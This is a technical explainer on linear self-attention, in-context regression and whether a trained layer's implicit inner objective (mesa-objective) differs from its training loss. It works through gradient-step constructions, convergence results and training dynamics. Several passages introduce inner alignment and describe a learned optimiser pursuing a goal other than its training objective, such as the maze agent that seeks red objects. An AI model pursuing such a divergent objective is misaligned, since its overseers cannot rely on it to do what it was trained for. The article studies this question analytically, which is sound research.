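# Whether the objective learned inside linear self-attention can differ from the training loss, and how to tell

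## Linear attention, in-context regression and the two objectives

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, a large language model given a few French words with their English translations, followed by another French word, will usually translate the last word. Much of the theory of this ability comes from a far smaller system, a single layer of linear self-attention that solves regression problems by predicting a number from a list of other numbers.

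Researchers train a linear self-attention layer to make its average prediction error small over many prompts. On a single prompt, the trained layer's calculation looks like a step of gradient descent on an inner loss, which measures how well a temporary linear model fits the examples in that prompt. The question is whether this inner loss, which nobody wrote into the layer, can differ from the training loss, and what evidence would show the difference. The same question arises in AI safety about much larger systems, which might come to pursue an objective other than the one used to train them, but for the linear layer it can be stated exactly.

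### Attention without the softmax

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, represents its input as a sequence of vectors (tokens), and its attention layers combine information across them. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) describes the mechanism in terms of queries, keys and values. The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, and these scores set how much of each value enters the output. In the standard version the scores first pass through the softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one:

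output_i = Σ_j softmax_j(k_j·q_i / √d_k) v_j

Here d_k is the length of the key vectors. Linear self-attention keeps the plain products and, as *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) puts it, replaces the softmax with a mean:

output_i = (1/n) Σ_j (k_j·q_i) v_j, for n tokens

If two tokens have scores 1 and 2 (leaving out the √d_k), softmax gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and linear attention gives them 0.5 and 1. If the query doubles in length, the scores become 2 and 4. The softmax weights move to 0.12 and 0.88, while the linear weights double. Linear weights can also be negative. Replacing softmax with linear attention saves computation on long inputs, because the sum over keys and values is the same for every query and can be computed once. It also makes the output a polynomial in the tokens and the model's parameters, which theorists can average and differentiate by hand.

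### The regression prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set the task that most later work adopted. For each prompt, they draw a new random vector w* and random inputs x_i, then compute the answers y_i = w*·x_i. The prompt contains the pairs (x_i, y_i), which form the context, and one further input x_q, the query, whose answer the model must predict. (This query is a piece of data, not one of the query vectors inside attention.) For example, in one dimension with w* = 2, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, for which the right answer is 6. Because w* changes with each prompt, the model cannot simply store it in its weights.

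Garg and colleagues checked that their model's results could not be explained by memorizing the vectors w* it saw in training. The model, a standard 12-layer transformer with softmax attention, saw 32 million different vectors. Predicting with the best of these on a new 20-dimensional prompt would give an error of about 0.2, whereas the trained model's error after 40 examples was below 0.001.

For the linear layer, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, write the prompt as a matrix Z with one column per token and a zero where the hidden answer belongs:

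| | token 1 | token 2 | … | token N | query token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| input | x_1 | x_2 | … | x_N | x_q |
| answer | y_1 | y_2 | … | y_N | 0 |

They merge the key and query matrices into one matrix W^KQ, and the value matrix and the output projection into another, W^PV. The whole layer is then

f(Z; θ) = Z + W^PV Z (Zᵀ W^KQ Z) / N, with θ = (W^KQ, W^PV).

The bracketed term is the matrix of all key-query products, and W^PV Z contains the values. The prediction ŷ is the bottom-right entry of the output, where Z had a zero. In training, the inputs come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Λ, and each w* comes from a standard normal distribution. Each training prompt has N examples, and a test prompt has M, which may differ from N.

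### Least squares, gradient steps and preconditioners

The standard way to recover w* from a context is least squares: choose the w that makes the squared errors on the examples as small as possible. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), half the average squared error is

R(w) = ¼[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 1.25(w − 2)²,

which is lowest at w = 2. Two averages over the context are enough to find that point. One is b, the average of y_i x_i, here (2 + 8)/2 = 5. The other is S, the average of x_i², here (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The least-squares answer is b/S = 2. With several dimensions S is the average of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ, and the answer is S⁻¹b whenever S has an inverse.

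Ridge regression adds a penalty (k/2)w² to R, which moves the minimizing w to b/(S + k). With k = 0.5, the example gives 5/3 (about 1.67), which is closer to zero than the true value. The penalty makes the estimate worse here because the answers are exact, but it helps when they contain noise. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) adds noise of variance σ² to the answers. In its setting, ridge regression with k = σ²/M is the best possible predictor.

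Gradient descent reaches the minimum in steps instead of by a formula. The slope of R at w is Sw − b, and a step of size η replaces w by w − η(Sw − b). Starting from w = 0, one step gives w = ηb. In the example, a step size of 0.1 gives w = 0.5 and cuts R from 5 to about 2.8. A step size of 0.4 gives w = 2, the minimum. A step size of 1 overshoots to w = 5, where R is 11.25, worse than at the start. With a step size of 1, the result is the raw average b, which Garg and colleagues used as a simple baseline estimate of w*. It did far worse than least squares.

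Whether a step size suits a prompt depends on the spread of the inputs. For inputs with mean zero, the variance is the long-run average of x². The covariance matrix Λ extends this to several dimensions. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. S is the same average taken over the few inputs in the prompt. Even when Λ = 1, a prompt whose inputs happen to be 1 and 2 has S = (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5.

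With more than one dimension, a single step size may not work for any prompt. Let the inputs be (2, 0) and (0, 1) and let w* = (1, 1), so that the answers are 2 and 1. Then b = (2, 0.5). One step of size 0.5 from zero gives (1, 0.25), which is correct in the first coordinate but 0.75 too low in the second. A step of size 2 gives (4, 1), which is correct in the second coordinate but 3 too high in the first. A preconditioner is a matrix A that multiplies the gradient, setting a separate step size for each direction. With 0.5 and 2 on the diagonal of A, one step lands on (1, 1). In one dimension, A is just the number η. Zhang and colleagues explain why a preconditioner is needed in general. With a long context, a plain step of size 1 from zero lands near Λw*, which is a poor estimate of w* unless Λ is close to the identity matrix.

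### The two objectives

The base objective, or training loss, is

L(θ) = ½ E[(ŷ − w*·x_q)²],

where E is the average over all the random draws that make up a training prompt: w*, the N inputs and the query. Training changes θ to lower it.

The usual candidate for the inner objective, the mesa-objective, is the least-squares loss on the context,

R(w) = (1/2M) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)².

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the weights have a certain sparse form, the layer's output equals, up to a sign convention, the prediction after one step of preconditioned gradient descent on R from w = 0. R is still only a candidate for the learned objective. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers trained to predict the next item of a sequence take a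 plain gradient step on a least-squares loss when the data meet a particular condition, but not in general.

L is a function of θ, which is fixed once training ends, while R is a function of w, a model that exists only while the layer processes one prompt. Each new prompt defines a new R. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for sequence models, between θ, whose optimisation experimenters control directly, and the inner parameters Φ, which are held in the model's short-term memory.

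A one-dimensional layer makes the contrast plain. Suppose that θ has shrunk to one adjustable number a, so that the prediction is a·b·x_q. For standard normal inputs and N = 2, the training loss works out as

L(a) = ½ E[(aS − 1)²] = a² − a + ½,

with its minimum at a = ½. (The average of S is 1 and the average of S² is 2.) The mesa-objective for the prompt above is 1.25(w − 2)². There is no w in L, which averages over every prompt, and no a in R. To ask whether the two functions are equal makes no sense until something connects their variables.

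The connection is that each θ assigns a temporary model to each prompt, here w = ab. The query error on a single prompt then becomes a function of w as well. Averaged over possible queries, with w* held fixed, it is

½(w − w*)ᵀ Λ (w − w*),

and when the answers contain no noise, R can be rewritten as

½(w − w*)ᵀ S (w − w*).

So for one prompt the two losses have the same shape, but one uses the training covariance Λ and the other uses the covariance S of the actual examples. In the running example they are 0.5(w − 2)² and 1.25(w − 2)². Both are lowest at w = 2, yet the layer with the best possible a gives w = ½ × 5 = 2.5 and predicts 7.5 when the true value is 6. This can happen even with perfect training, because the layer uses the same a for every prompt, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the inner objective is wrong.

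### Base objective, mesa-objective and inner alignment

The vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Training is a search through possible systems, and the base objective is the criterion that guides the search. Sometimes the system it finds also runs an optimisation process. Such a system is called a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to choose among outputs is its mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intended, which hardly arises in the regression task because low squared error on the query is what the experimenters want.

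Their toy example is an agent that learns to walk through mazes to a door, in a training set where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned the second objective will walk competently to a red object instead of a door. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review, likewise makes the general point that nothing guarantees that the two objectives coincide, because they only have to agree on the training data.

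Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective, which depends on a system's internal workings, from the behavioural objective, which is whatever the system's outputs appear to optimise, so that even a bottle cap has one. R might likewise only describe the layer's outputs, and whether the layer is an optimiser at all is disputed.

The general framework has the same mismatch of variables. A forum post, *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework*, argues that a mesa-objective can never "agree" with a base objective, but concedes that this changes little for the practical problem. *What is inner alignment?* avoids most of the difficulty by defining misalignment for a system trained across many tasks, each itself a learning problem. Under this definition, the system is misaligned if the reward function it implicitly represents doesn't match the desired one on a task at test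 time. Both functions then concern the same task. In regression, the corresponding comparison is the one above between R and the query error on one prompt.

Nobody can yet write down the mesa-objective of a large network, or be sure that it has one. Hubinger and colleagues argued mostly from theory, and described the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood. The linear self-attention layer appealed to researchers because the ideal answer to each prompt is known, the trained weights have a formula, and even the course of training can be solved. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) simplify the layer until its prediction is linear in the weights that matter, and then give those weights exactly at every moment of training on a finite set of prompts.

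It is less certain how well the small model represents real transformers. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, trained three-layer linear transformers on five-dimensional regression and reproduced several oddities of full-scale training, including the large advantage of Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, over stochastic gradient descent. This is good evidence about how such networks train, but only indirect evidence about what they compute afterwards. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, note that linear attention is becoming more common in working models. They also find that when the answers depend nonlinearly on w*·x, the layer uses only the linear part of the relationship. The rest acts as noise, which neither more training prompts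 nor more varied ones will remove.

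## Reading a gradient step from the trained weights

To show that a trained linear layer takes a gradient step, researchers had to find weights that make it do so and show that training arrives at them. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) derived such weights algebraically and showed by experiment that training arrives at them. Later papers supplied proofs and an exact formula for the trained weights. The formula can also be used in reverse to infer something about the training data from the weights.

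### The one-step construction

The construction takes each example as a token (x_i, y_i) and lets the inner model start from any weights w_0. It has four parts:

- The key and query matrices both keep x and delete y, so the score between example i and the query is x_i·x_q.
- The value matrix turns each token into the number w_0·x_i − y_i, the error of the starting model on that example.
- The projection matrix multiplies everything by η/N, where η is the step size.
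- The query token starts with −w_0·x_q in its answer slot.

The layer therefore adds this to the query's answer slot:

(η/N) Σ (w_0·x_i − y_i)(x_i·x_q).

The gradient of R at w_0 is (1/N) Σ (w_0·x_i − y_i) x_i, so the added amount is η∇R(w_0)·x_q. The slot then holds −(w_0 − η∇R(w_0))·x_q. Multiplying this by −1 gives the prediction after one gradient step.

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3, a step size of 0.1 and w_0 = 0, the scores are 3 and 6 and the values are −2 and −4. Their products add up to −30, and multiplying by 0.1/2 gives −1.5. The prediction is the negative of this, 1.5, which matches the earlier gradient step of the same size, since that step gave w = 0.5 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The query token's score with itself is 9, but its value is zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. When w_0 is not zero, the query token's value is not zero either, and the construction has to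 leave that token out of the sum.

The layer applies the same update to every token without explicitly storing w = 0.5. The update changes the context answers from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3, which are the errors that remain after the gradient step. The loss of w = 0 on these new answers equals the loss of w = 0.5 on the old ones, about 2.8. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues therefore describe the step as an update to the data instead of the weights.

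### Which blocks have to be zero

With the merged matrices W^PV and W^KQ, only the last row of the first and the first d columns of the second affect the prediction, where d is the number of input dimensions. Call that last row (rᵀ, c), where c is the bottom-right corner. Call the upper part of those columns B, a d × d block, and the row beneath it gᵀ. Multiplying out the layer gives four terms:

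ŷ = c bᵀB x_q + (r·b)(g·x_q) + rᵀ(S + x_q x_qᵀ/N)B x_q + c m (g·x_q),

where m is the average of y_i² over the context.

The first term is the model's prediction after a gradient step from zero. With preconditioner A, that step gives w = Ab, and here A = cBᵀ.

The third term contains no answers at all, and the last contains only their squares. If w* changed sign, every answer in the prompt would change sign, and so would the correct prediction, but these two terms would stay as they were. Since w* and −w* are equally likely in training, the two terms can only add to the average error. The second term does change sign, but it merely adds a matrix of rank one to the preconditioner, which B could have supplied by itself. So the lowest training loss is available with r = 0 and g = 0. In two or more dimensions it is available in no other way, because a layer that kept r or g without paying for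 the unwanted terms would be left with a preconditioner that works along a single direction. (In one dimension there is an alternative with c = 0 and B = 0, in which the layer compares answers and adds up inputs.)

The weights can still be rescaled without changing any prediction, by multiplying W^PV by any nonzero number γ and dividing W^KQ by γ. Neither matrix therefore means much alone, and only the product cB is meaningful.

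### Training arrives at these weights

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained a single layer on ten-dimensional prompts with ten examples each, drawing new prompts at every training step. They compared it with a layer that used the constructed weights, with η tuned on 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 further tasks, the two layers had the same loss, and the linear models they implied were almost perfectly aligned.

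Two different mechanisms could produce the same predictions, so the experimenters also compared the weights. They fixed the relative scale of the two matrices by dividing W^KQ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplying W^PV by the same number. The trained matrices then visibly matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss as either. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once per prompt. Both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged with full-size updates, but they lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps when each update was scaled to 0.75 of its size.

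Ahn, Cheng and colleagues replaced the observation with a theorem. Their Theorem 1 covers the training distribution set out earlier. In the notation used here, and leaving out their minus signs, the training loss is at its global minimum when r = 0, g = 0, c = 1 and

B = Γ⁻¹, with Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ / N) I,

up to the rescaling by γ. Here tr Λ is the sum of the variances in all directions.

This locates the minimum without showing that training gets there, which is a real gap because the loss is not convex in the weights. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) draws the same line between the early papers, crediting Zhang, Frei and Bartlett with the proof of convergence. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over unlimited prompts. It needs a particular start:

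- W^PV is zero except for its corner, c = σ.
- W^KQ is zero except for its upper block, B = σΘΘᵀ, where Θ is any matrix for which ΘΘᵀ has norm 1 and ΘΛ is not zero.
- The scale σ is small enough that σ²‖Γ‖√d < 2, where ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ.

From there gradient flow converges to c = (tr Γ⁻²)^¼ and B = Γ⁻¹/(tr Γ⁻²)^¼. These values also settle the rescaling, because a start in which the two matrices have equal size keeps them equal throughout training. The learned prediction is

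ŷ = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ b,

one preconditioned gradient step from w = 0 with A = Γ⁻¹.

The theorem assumes that the blocks r and g start at zero, and they stay zero throughout, so it does not show that training would drive non-zero blocks to zero. The best evidence for that is still the experiments, together with the argument that non-zero blocks raise the loss.

For isotropic inputs, meaning Λ = I, Mahankali and colleagues prove a matching theorem that allows noise in the answers. Every set of weights that minimises the training loss makes the layer take one plain gradient step. Their proof begins by showing that, apart from a constant, the training loss is the average squared distance between the layer's w and the ridge regression solution for the same context. The layer cannot compute ridge regression, which requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt, and a gradient step turns out to be the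 closest it can come. With noise of variance σ² (no relation to the starting scale above), their formula for the step size simplifies to

η = 1 / (1 + (d + 1 + σ²)/N)

when the gradient is an average over the context. Without noise this is exactly what Γ⁻¹ gives for Λ = I. In one dimension with two examples it equals ½, the best value of a in the earlier example, and noise of variance 1 lowers it to 0.4.

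### What each part of Γ does

Γ comes from choosing A to minimize the squared error. Without noise, b = Sw*, so the layer's model is w = ASw*. Averaged over w*, the squared error is smallest when A times the average of S² equals the average of S. The average of S is Λ, and for normally distributed inputs the average of S² is ΓΛ. The condition is then AΓΛ = Λ, which gives A = Γ⁻¹.

If every context had exactly S = Λ, the best preconditioner would be Λ⁻¹. Γ includes corrections because S, computed from only N examples, is a noisy estimate of Λ. If the coordinates are independent and the first has variance λ_1, then S_11 equals λ_1 on average, but it fluctuates, so its square averages λ_1²(1 + 2/N). For each other coordinate j, the entry S_1j measures how coordinates 1 and j vary together. It averages zero, but its square averages λ_1λ_j/N, because independent coordinates can look correlated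 by chance in a short context. Variation in one coordinate then affects the estimate for the other. Adding the average squares over all coordinates and dividing by λ_1 gives (1 + 1/N)λ_1 + tr Λ/N, the first entry of Γ.

The tr Λ term is the same in every direction, much like the penalty in ridge regression, and Ahn and colleagues describe it as a regulariser. It matters most when prompts are short and inputs vary widely.

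Take Λ = diag(1, 0.1), meaning variances of 1 and 0.1 in two independent directions, and N = 10. Then tr Λ / N = 0.11, and:

| Direction | Variance λ | (1 + 1/N)λ | tr Λ / N | Γ | Preconditioner 1/Γ | 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 1.21 | 0.826 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 4.545 | 10 |

The trace term is a small correction in the first direction. In the second direction, it is as large as the main term and the learned step is less than half of 1/λ, so the layer shrinks its estimates much more.

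Theorem 4.1 also gives the individual weights for this case. The corner c converges to 2.149 and B converges to diag(0.3845, 2.115), from any permitted start with σ below about 1.08.

### From the weights back to the training data

Now suppose that only these trained weights are available. Four steps lead back to the training distribution.

1. Check that r and g are close to zero. If they are not, the layer is doing something besides a gradient step from w = 0.
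2. Multiply c by B. This gives A = diag(0.826, 4.545), whatever the scaling of the two matrices.
3. Invert A to get Γ = diag(1.21, 0.22).
4. Solve for Λ. The trace of Γ is tr Λ × (N + d + 1)/N, so with N = 10 and d = 2, tr Λ = 1.43 × 10/13 = 1.1. Subtracting tr Λ / N = 0.11 from each entry of Γ and dividing by 1.1 returns variances of 1 and 0.1.

If the input coordinates are correlated, Γ is not diagonal, but it has the same eigenvectors as Λ. The procedure then recovers those eigenvectors too.

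The fourth step depends on facts that the weights do not contain. It takes N as known, and it assumes answers without noise and a standard normal w*. Noise of variance σ² adds σ²/N to every diagonal entry of Γ, just as the trace term does. The distribution of w* matters as well. For inputs that are not isotropic, Mahankali and colleagues give w* the covariance Λ⁻¹ and point out that this differs from the assumption of Ahn and colleagues. Under their assumption, and without noise, the inverse of the preconditioner becomes (1 + (d + 1)/N)Λ. Each of the following training set-ups leads to the same preconditioner, diag(0.826, 4.545):

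| Training set-up | Variances of the inputs |
|---|---|
| N = 10, no noise, standard normal w* | 1 and 0.1 |
| N = 20, no noise, standard normal w* | 1.093 and 0.150 |
| N = 10, noise of variance 0.5, standard normal w* | 0.962 and 0.062 |
| N = 10, no noise, w* with covariance Λ⁻¹ | 0.931 and 0.169 |

In the noiseless case with standard normal w*, every prompt length from four upwards gives a possible answer. The weights do show reliably that inputs varied several times more in the first direction than in the second, but not the exact variances. (Knowing the training data would not settle the inner objective either, since rival readings of the same weights exist.)

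The formula for Γ also assumes unlimited training prompts. Bai and Huang studied training on a fixed number of prompts, using ten-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per prompt. After training on ten prompts, the layer reproduced those prompts' answers almost perfectly, but its error on new prompts had risen during training. With 100 training prompts, the error on new prompts fell throughout training. As the number of training prompts grew, the learned key-query block came to resemble the identity matrix, which is the right form for their isotropic inputs.

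Their calculation also shows which weights a small training set doesn't determine. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and with fewer than d² prompts, moving the weights in some directions doesn't change the training loss. The weights' components along those directions come from their starting values or from random noise in training, so inverting a matrix trained this way would partly recover its random starting values.

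### Predicting the next item of a sequence

Language models learn to predict the next item of a sequence without labelled pairs (x_i, y_i). Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues adapted the construction to this case in their Proposition 1. The data are vectors s_1, s_2, …, and the inner model is a matrix Φ that predicts each vector from the one before it. The inner loss at time t is the sum of ½‖s_{k+1} − Φs_k‖² over the steps seen so far.

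Each token has three parts, [Φ_0 s_t, s_t, s_{t−1}]: the next vector as predicted by the starting weights Φ_0, the current vector, and the previous vector. The key-query product compares s_{k−1}, from an earlier token k, with s_t, so it measures how much an earlier input resembles the current one. The value is η(s_k − Φ_0 s_{k−1}), the starting model's error on that earlier step, scaled by η. The layer multiplies each value by its key-query product and adds the sum to the first part of the current token, Φ_0 s_t. The result is (Φ_0 − η∇L_t(Φ_0)) s_t, the prediction after one gradient step on the inner loss L_t.

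The sequence 1, 2, 4 shows how this contains the regression task. At the third item, the earlier steps supply the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the current item, 4, is the query. With Φ_0 = 0 the scores are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8, and the values are 2η and 4η, which adds up to 40η. A step size of 0.1 predicts 4, and a step size of 0.2 predicts 8, the correct continuation. (The best step size differs from the 0.4 of the regression example because this loss is a sum over the two pairs, not an average.)

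The experimenters then trained a single linear self-attention layer on sequences from random linear systems. Each token already held the current and previous vectors, with zeros in the first part. During training, the layer's loss converged to that of one gradient step with the step size η and starting weights Φ_0 both tuned. The trained weight matrices also showed the pattern of Proposition 1. With η and Φ_0 fitted, the construction reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly.

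This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the regression result, because Φ_0 is a matrix of free parameters. But the fit has far fewer free parameters than the layer has weights, and Φ_0 has a sensible meaning. It is the model the layer uses before it sees any data, and training sets it so that one gradient step improves it as much as possible.

### The path that training takes

The convergence theorem describes the weights at the end of training, while work from 2025 and 2026 traces how they change during training. If training stops early, the layer has different weights from the converged layer and computes a different answer.

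Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the layer in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. With one merged key-query matrix, training from small weights has only two fixed points, an unstable one at zero and the global minimum, so the loss stays flat at first and then drops once. They derived the full course of training for Λ = I, where the prediction is always a multiple of b·x_q and the multiplier follows an S-shaped curve up to the optimal step size. The layer's preconditioner therefore has the right form from the start, and only its size has to grow.

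Practical transformers keep the key and query matrices separate. With separate matrices and several attention heads (copies of the mechanism that work side by side), the layer can represent the same final solution, but training reaches it differently. Training now has 2^d fixed points, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of Λ that the layer might have learned. Starting from small weights, it visits d + 1 of them in order. The layer learns the direction with the largest variance first, plateaus, learns the next direction, and so on. At each plateau, it performs principal component regression, which fits a linear model using only the directions in which the inputs vary most.

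In the example with variances 1 and 0.1, the preconditioner starts near zero, pauses near diag(0.826, 0), and then reaches diag(0.826, 4.545). The training loss falls from 0.55 to 0.137 and then to 0.114. The time needed to learn a direction with variance λ grows as 1/λ², so the second direction takes about 100 times as long as the first. Because learning it is slow and lowers the loss only slightly, an experimenter could easily mistake the pause for the end of training.

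The recovery procedure then fails badly. Suppose training stops when the second entry of the preconditioner has reached only 0.1. Inverting the preconditioner gives Γ = diag(1.21, 10), and solving for Λ gives variances of about 0.32 and 8.3. The procedure therefore assigns the largest variance to the direction in which the inputs varied least. Checking r and g doesn't reveal the error, because both are zero, as they should be.

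Simulations supported the theory. With four-dimensional inputs and rank-one key and query matrices, the loss fell in four drops, and its value on each plateau matched the prediction. At each drop, the key weights of one more head aligned with a new eigenvector. Higher-rank matrices gave fewer noticeable plateaus, because one head could then learn several directions in quick succession. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also trained softmax versions of both layers and saw the same contrast between one drop and several.

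A related calculation gives the same order without the plateaus. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, apply gradient flow directly to the preconditioner, starting from zero and with very long contexts. Each eigenvalue of the preconditioner then follows its own equation. For one layer and a standard normal w*, the solution is

(1 − e^(−λ³t)) / λ,

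which approaches 1/λ at a rate of λ³. With variances of 1 and 0.1, the second direction takes 1,000 times as long as the first. They describe the result as a layer that memorises the covariance of its training inputs. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds a similar simplicity with separate key and query matrices that both start as small multiples of the identity. The principal directions stay fixed throughout training, and the layer only learns how strongly to scale each one.

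The order of learning depends on the optimiser as well as the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix about equally large in all directions. In that theory, all the heads learn at the same time instead of one after another, and an experiment without the theory's main simplification gave the same result. A preconditioner with missing directions is therefore a sign of unfinished training under ordinary gradient descent, but not necessarily under other optimisers.

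## Why one layer's weights fit several objectives

The trained layer's inner model, w = Γ⁻¹b, is exactly what one preconditioned gradient step on the squared error R produces. It also exactly minimises a different function, which contains no prediction errors. It can also be described as ridge regression with one component replaced. All three descriptions define the same function of the prompt, so they give the same predictions on every prompt, including prompts unlike those in training. They differ in what the layer is said to minimise and how well it does so.

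### Three exact readings

Multiplying out the squared error gives

R(w) = ½wᵀSw − b·w + ½m,

where m is again the average of y_i². The gradient at w = 0 is −b, so a step with preconditioner Γ⁻¹ lands on Γ⁻¹b, which is how von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues and Ahn, Cheng and colleagues read the layer. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* does the same for linear attention in general: its Theorem 1 obtains the layer from a single step of size ½ on a squared error, starting from zero.

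Now take a different function,

Q(w) = ½wᵀΓw − b·w.

The gradient of Q is Γw − b, which is zero only at w = Γ⁻¹b. Every eigenvalue of Γ is positive, so this point is the minimum, and on this reading the layer minimises its objective exactly. The term b·w is the average of y_i(w·x_i), each answer multiplied by the model's prediction for it. Q is therefore lower when predictions correlate with the answers, and its first term penalises large w. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) build linear attention from the same two parts. Their layer takes gradient steps on the correlation term plus a quadratic penalty that gradually reduces the influence of old examples. They point out that the correlation term is the energy function of a Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory.

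The third reading splits Γ in two:

Γ = Λ + K, with K = (Λ + (tr Λ)I)/N.

Ridge regression with the penalty ½wᵀKw has the solution (S + K)⁻¹b. (The ordinary ridge penalty is the case K = kI.) The layer computes (Λ + K)⁻¹b, which is the same formula with the training covariance Λ in place of the prompt's covariance S. The layer still minimises Q, but Q now looks like an approximate regression objective.

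*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) describes linear attention in general as least squares with the covariance of the keys replaced by the identity matrix. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) also describes it as a regression that treats its inputs as whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equal in variance. The trained layer fits this description if we include its learned rescaling in the keys and query, taking Γ^(−½)x_i as the keys and Γ^(−½)x_q as the query, so that the identity matrix replaces Γ.

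In the running one-dimensional example, Γ = 2, K = 1 and b = 5, so the layer's model is w = 2.5.

| Reading | Objective on this prompt | Its minimum | How the layer arrives at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 1.25(w − 2)² | 2 | One step of size 0.5 from zero, which overshoots |
| Exact minimum | w² − 5w | 2.5 | Solves the problem exactly |
| Ridge with a fixed covariance | 1.25(w − 2)² + 0.5w² | 1.43 | Uses 1 in place of S = 2.5 |

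The last row also depends on how we divide Γ into covariance and penalty, which the weights don't determine because they contain only the sum. If we count 1.5 as covariance and 0.5 as penalty, Γ and w stay the same, but the ridge solution for this prompt becomes 1.67.

### Why the curvature drops out

R and Q differ in their curvature, the matrix of second derivatives, which sets how fast the slope changes as w moves. The curvature of R is S and that of Q is Γ. More generally, let H be any symmetric matrix and let

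F(w) = ½wᵀHw − b·w.

The gradient is Hw − b. At w = 0, Hw is zero for every H, and a step with preconditioner A gives 0 − A(−b) = Ab. The result doesn't contain H, so the curvature of the objective can't be determined from a layer that takes one step from zero.

In the example, the objective is ½Hw² − 5w and the step size is 0.5. H = 2 gives Q, and H = 2.5 gives R up to a constant. With H = 0, the objective is the straight line −5w, which has no minimum. With H = −3, it has a maximum at w = −5/3 and no minimum. In every case, one step from w = 0 leads to w = 2.5.

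It seems reasonable to require that the step at least lower the objective, but this still leaves infinitely many choices of H. In the example the condition is H < 4, and in general 2Γ − H must have only positive eigenvalues. The squared error R does not always meet this requirement. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and w* = 1, then S = 6.5 and the layer returns w = 3.25, which raises R from 3.25 to about 16.5. The step never raises Q, because the layer always returns the w that minimizes Q, so the requirement favors Q over the squared error if it favors either.

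The objective doesn't have to be quadratic either. Suppose each answer is a label, +1 or −1. The usual loss for classification is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i)), and its average over the context has gradient −b/2 at w = 0. One gradient step from there with preconditioner 2A gives w = Ab, so on these prompts one step of classification is the same calculation as one step of regression.

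The layer's weights don't fit every loss. For example, the gradient of the average absolute error at zero depends on the answers only through their signs, so doubling every answer leaves the gradient unchanged but doubles the layer's w.

All of this depends on starting at zero. From another starting point w_0, the step gives w_0 − A(Hw_0 − b), which contains the product Hw_0. With w_0 = 1 in the example, a step on R leads to 2.25 and a step on Q to 2.5. The sequence-trained layers of von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues have a non-zero starting model, so they contain some evidence about curvature. A second layer also starts from a non-zero model, so S enters the calculation.

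Starting from zero weights also explains why two papers seem to disagree. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* assigns the squared error to linear attention, whereas *MesaNet* assigns linear attention the correlation reward and assigns the squared error to a different layer, DeltaNet. DeltaNet takes a squared-error step after each example, starting from its latest weights. With a step size of 0.1 and the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), its weight moves from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.92. Steps on the correlation reward move the weight to 0.2 and then to 1. A single squared-error step that sums both examples' gradients at zero also reaches 1. Both papers are right about linear attention because its update fits both objectives when the gradients are taken at zero, whereas DeltaNet also computes squared-error gradients at nonzero weights.

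### What the weights can rule out

Suppose that w = Ab minimises φ(w) − b·w for every b, where the penalty φ may depend on the inputs in the prompt but not on the answers. If φ is smooth and A has an inverse, the gradient of φ at the minimum equals b, so ∇φ(w) = A⁻¹w. The second derivatives of φ are therefore the entries of A⁻¹. This matrix is symmetric because the order of differentiation makes no difference, and it has no negative eigenvalues because a function doesn't curve downwards at its minimum. A must therefore also be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which makes it positive semidefinite.

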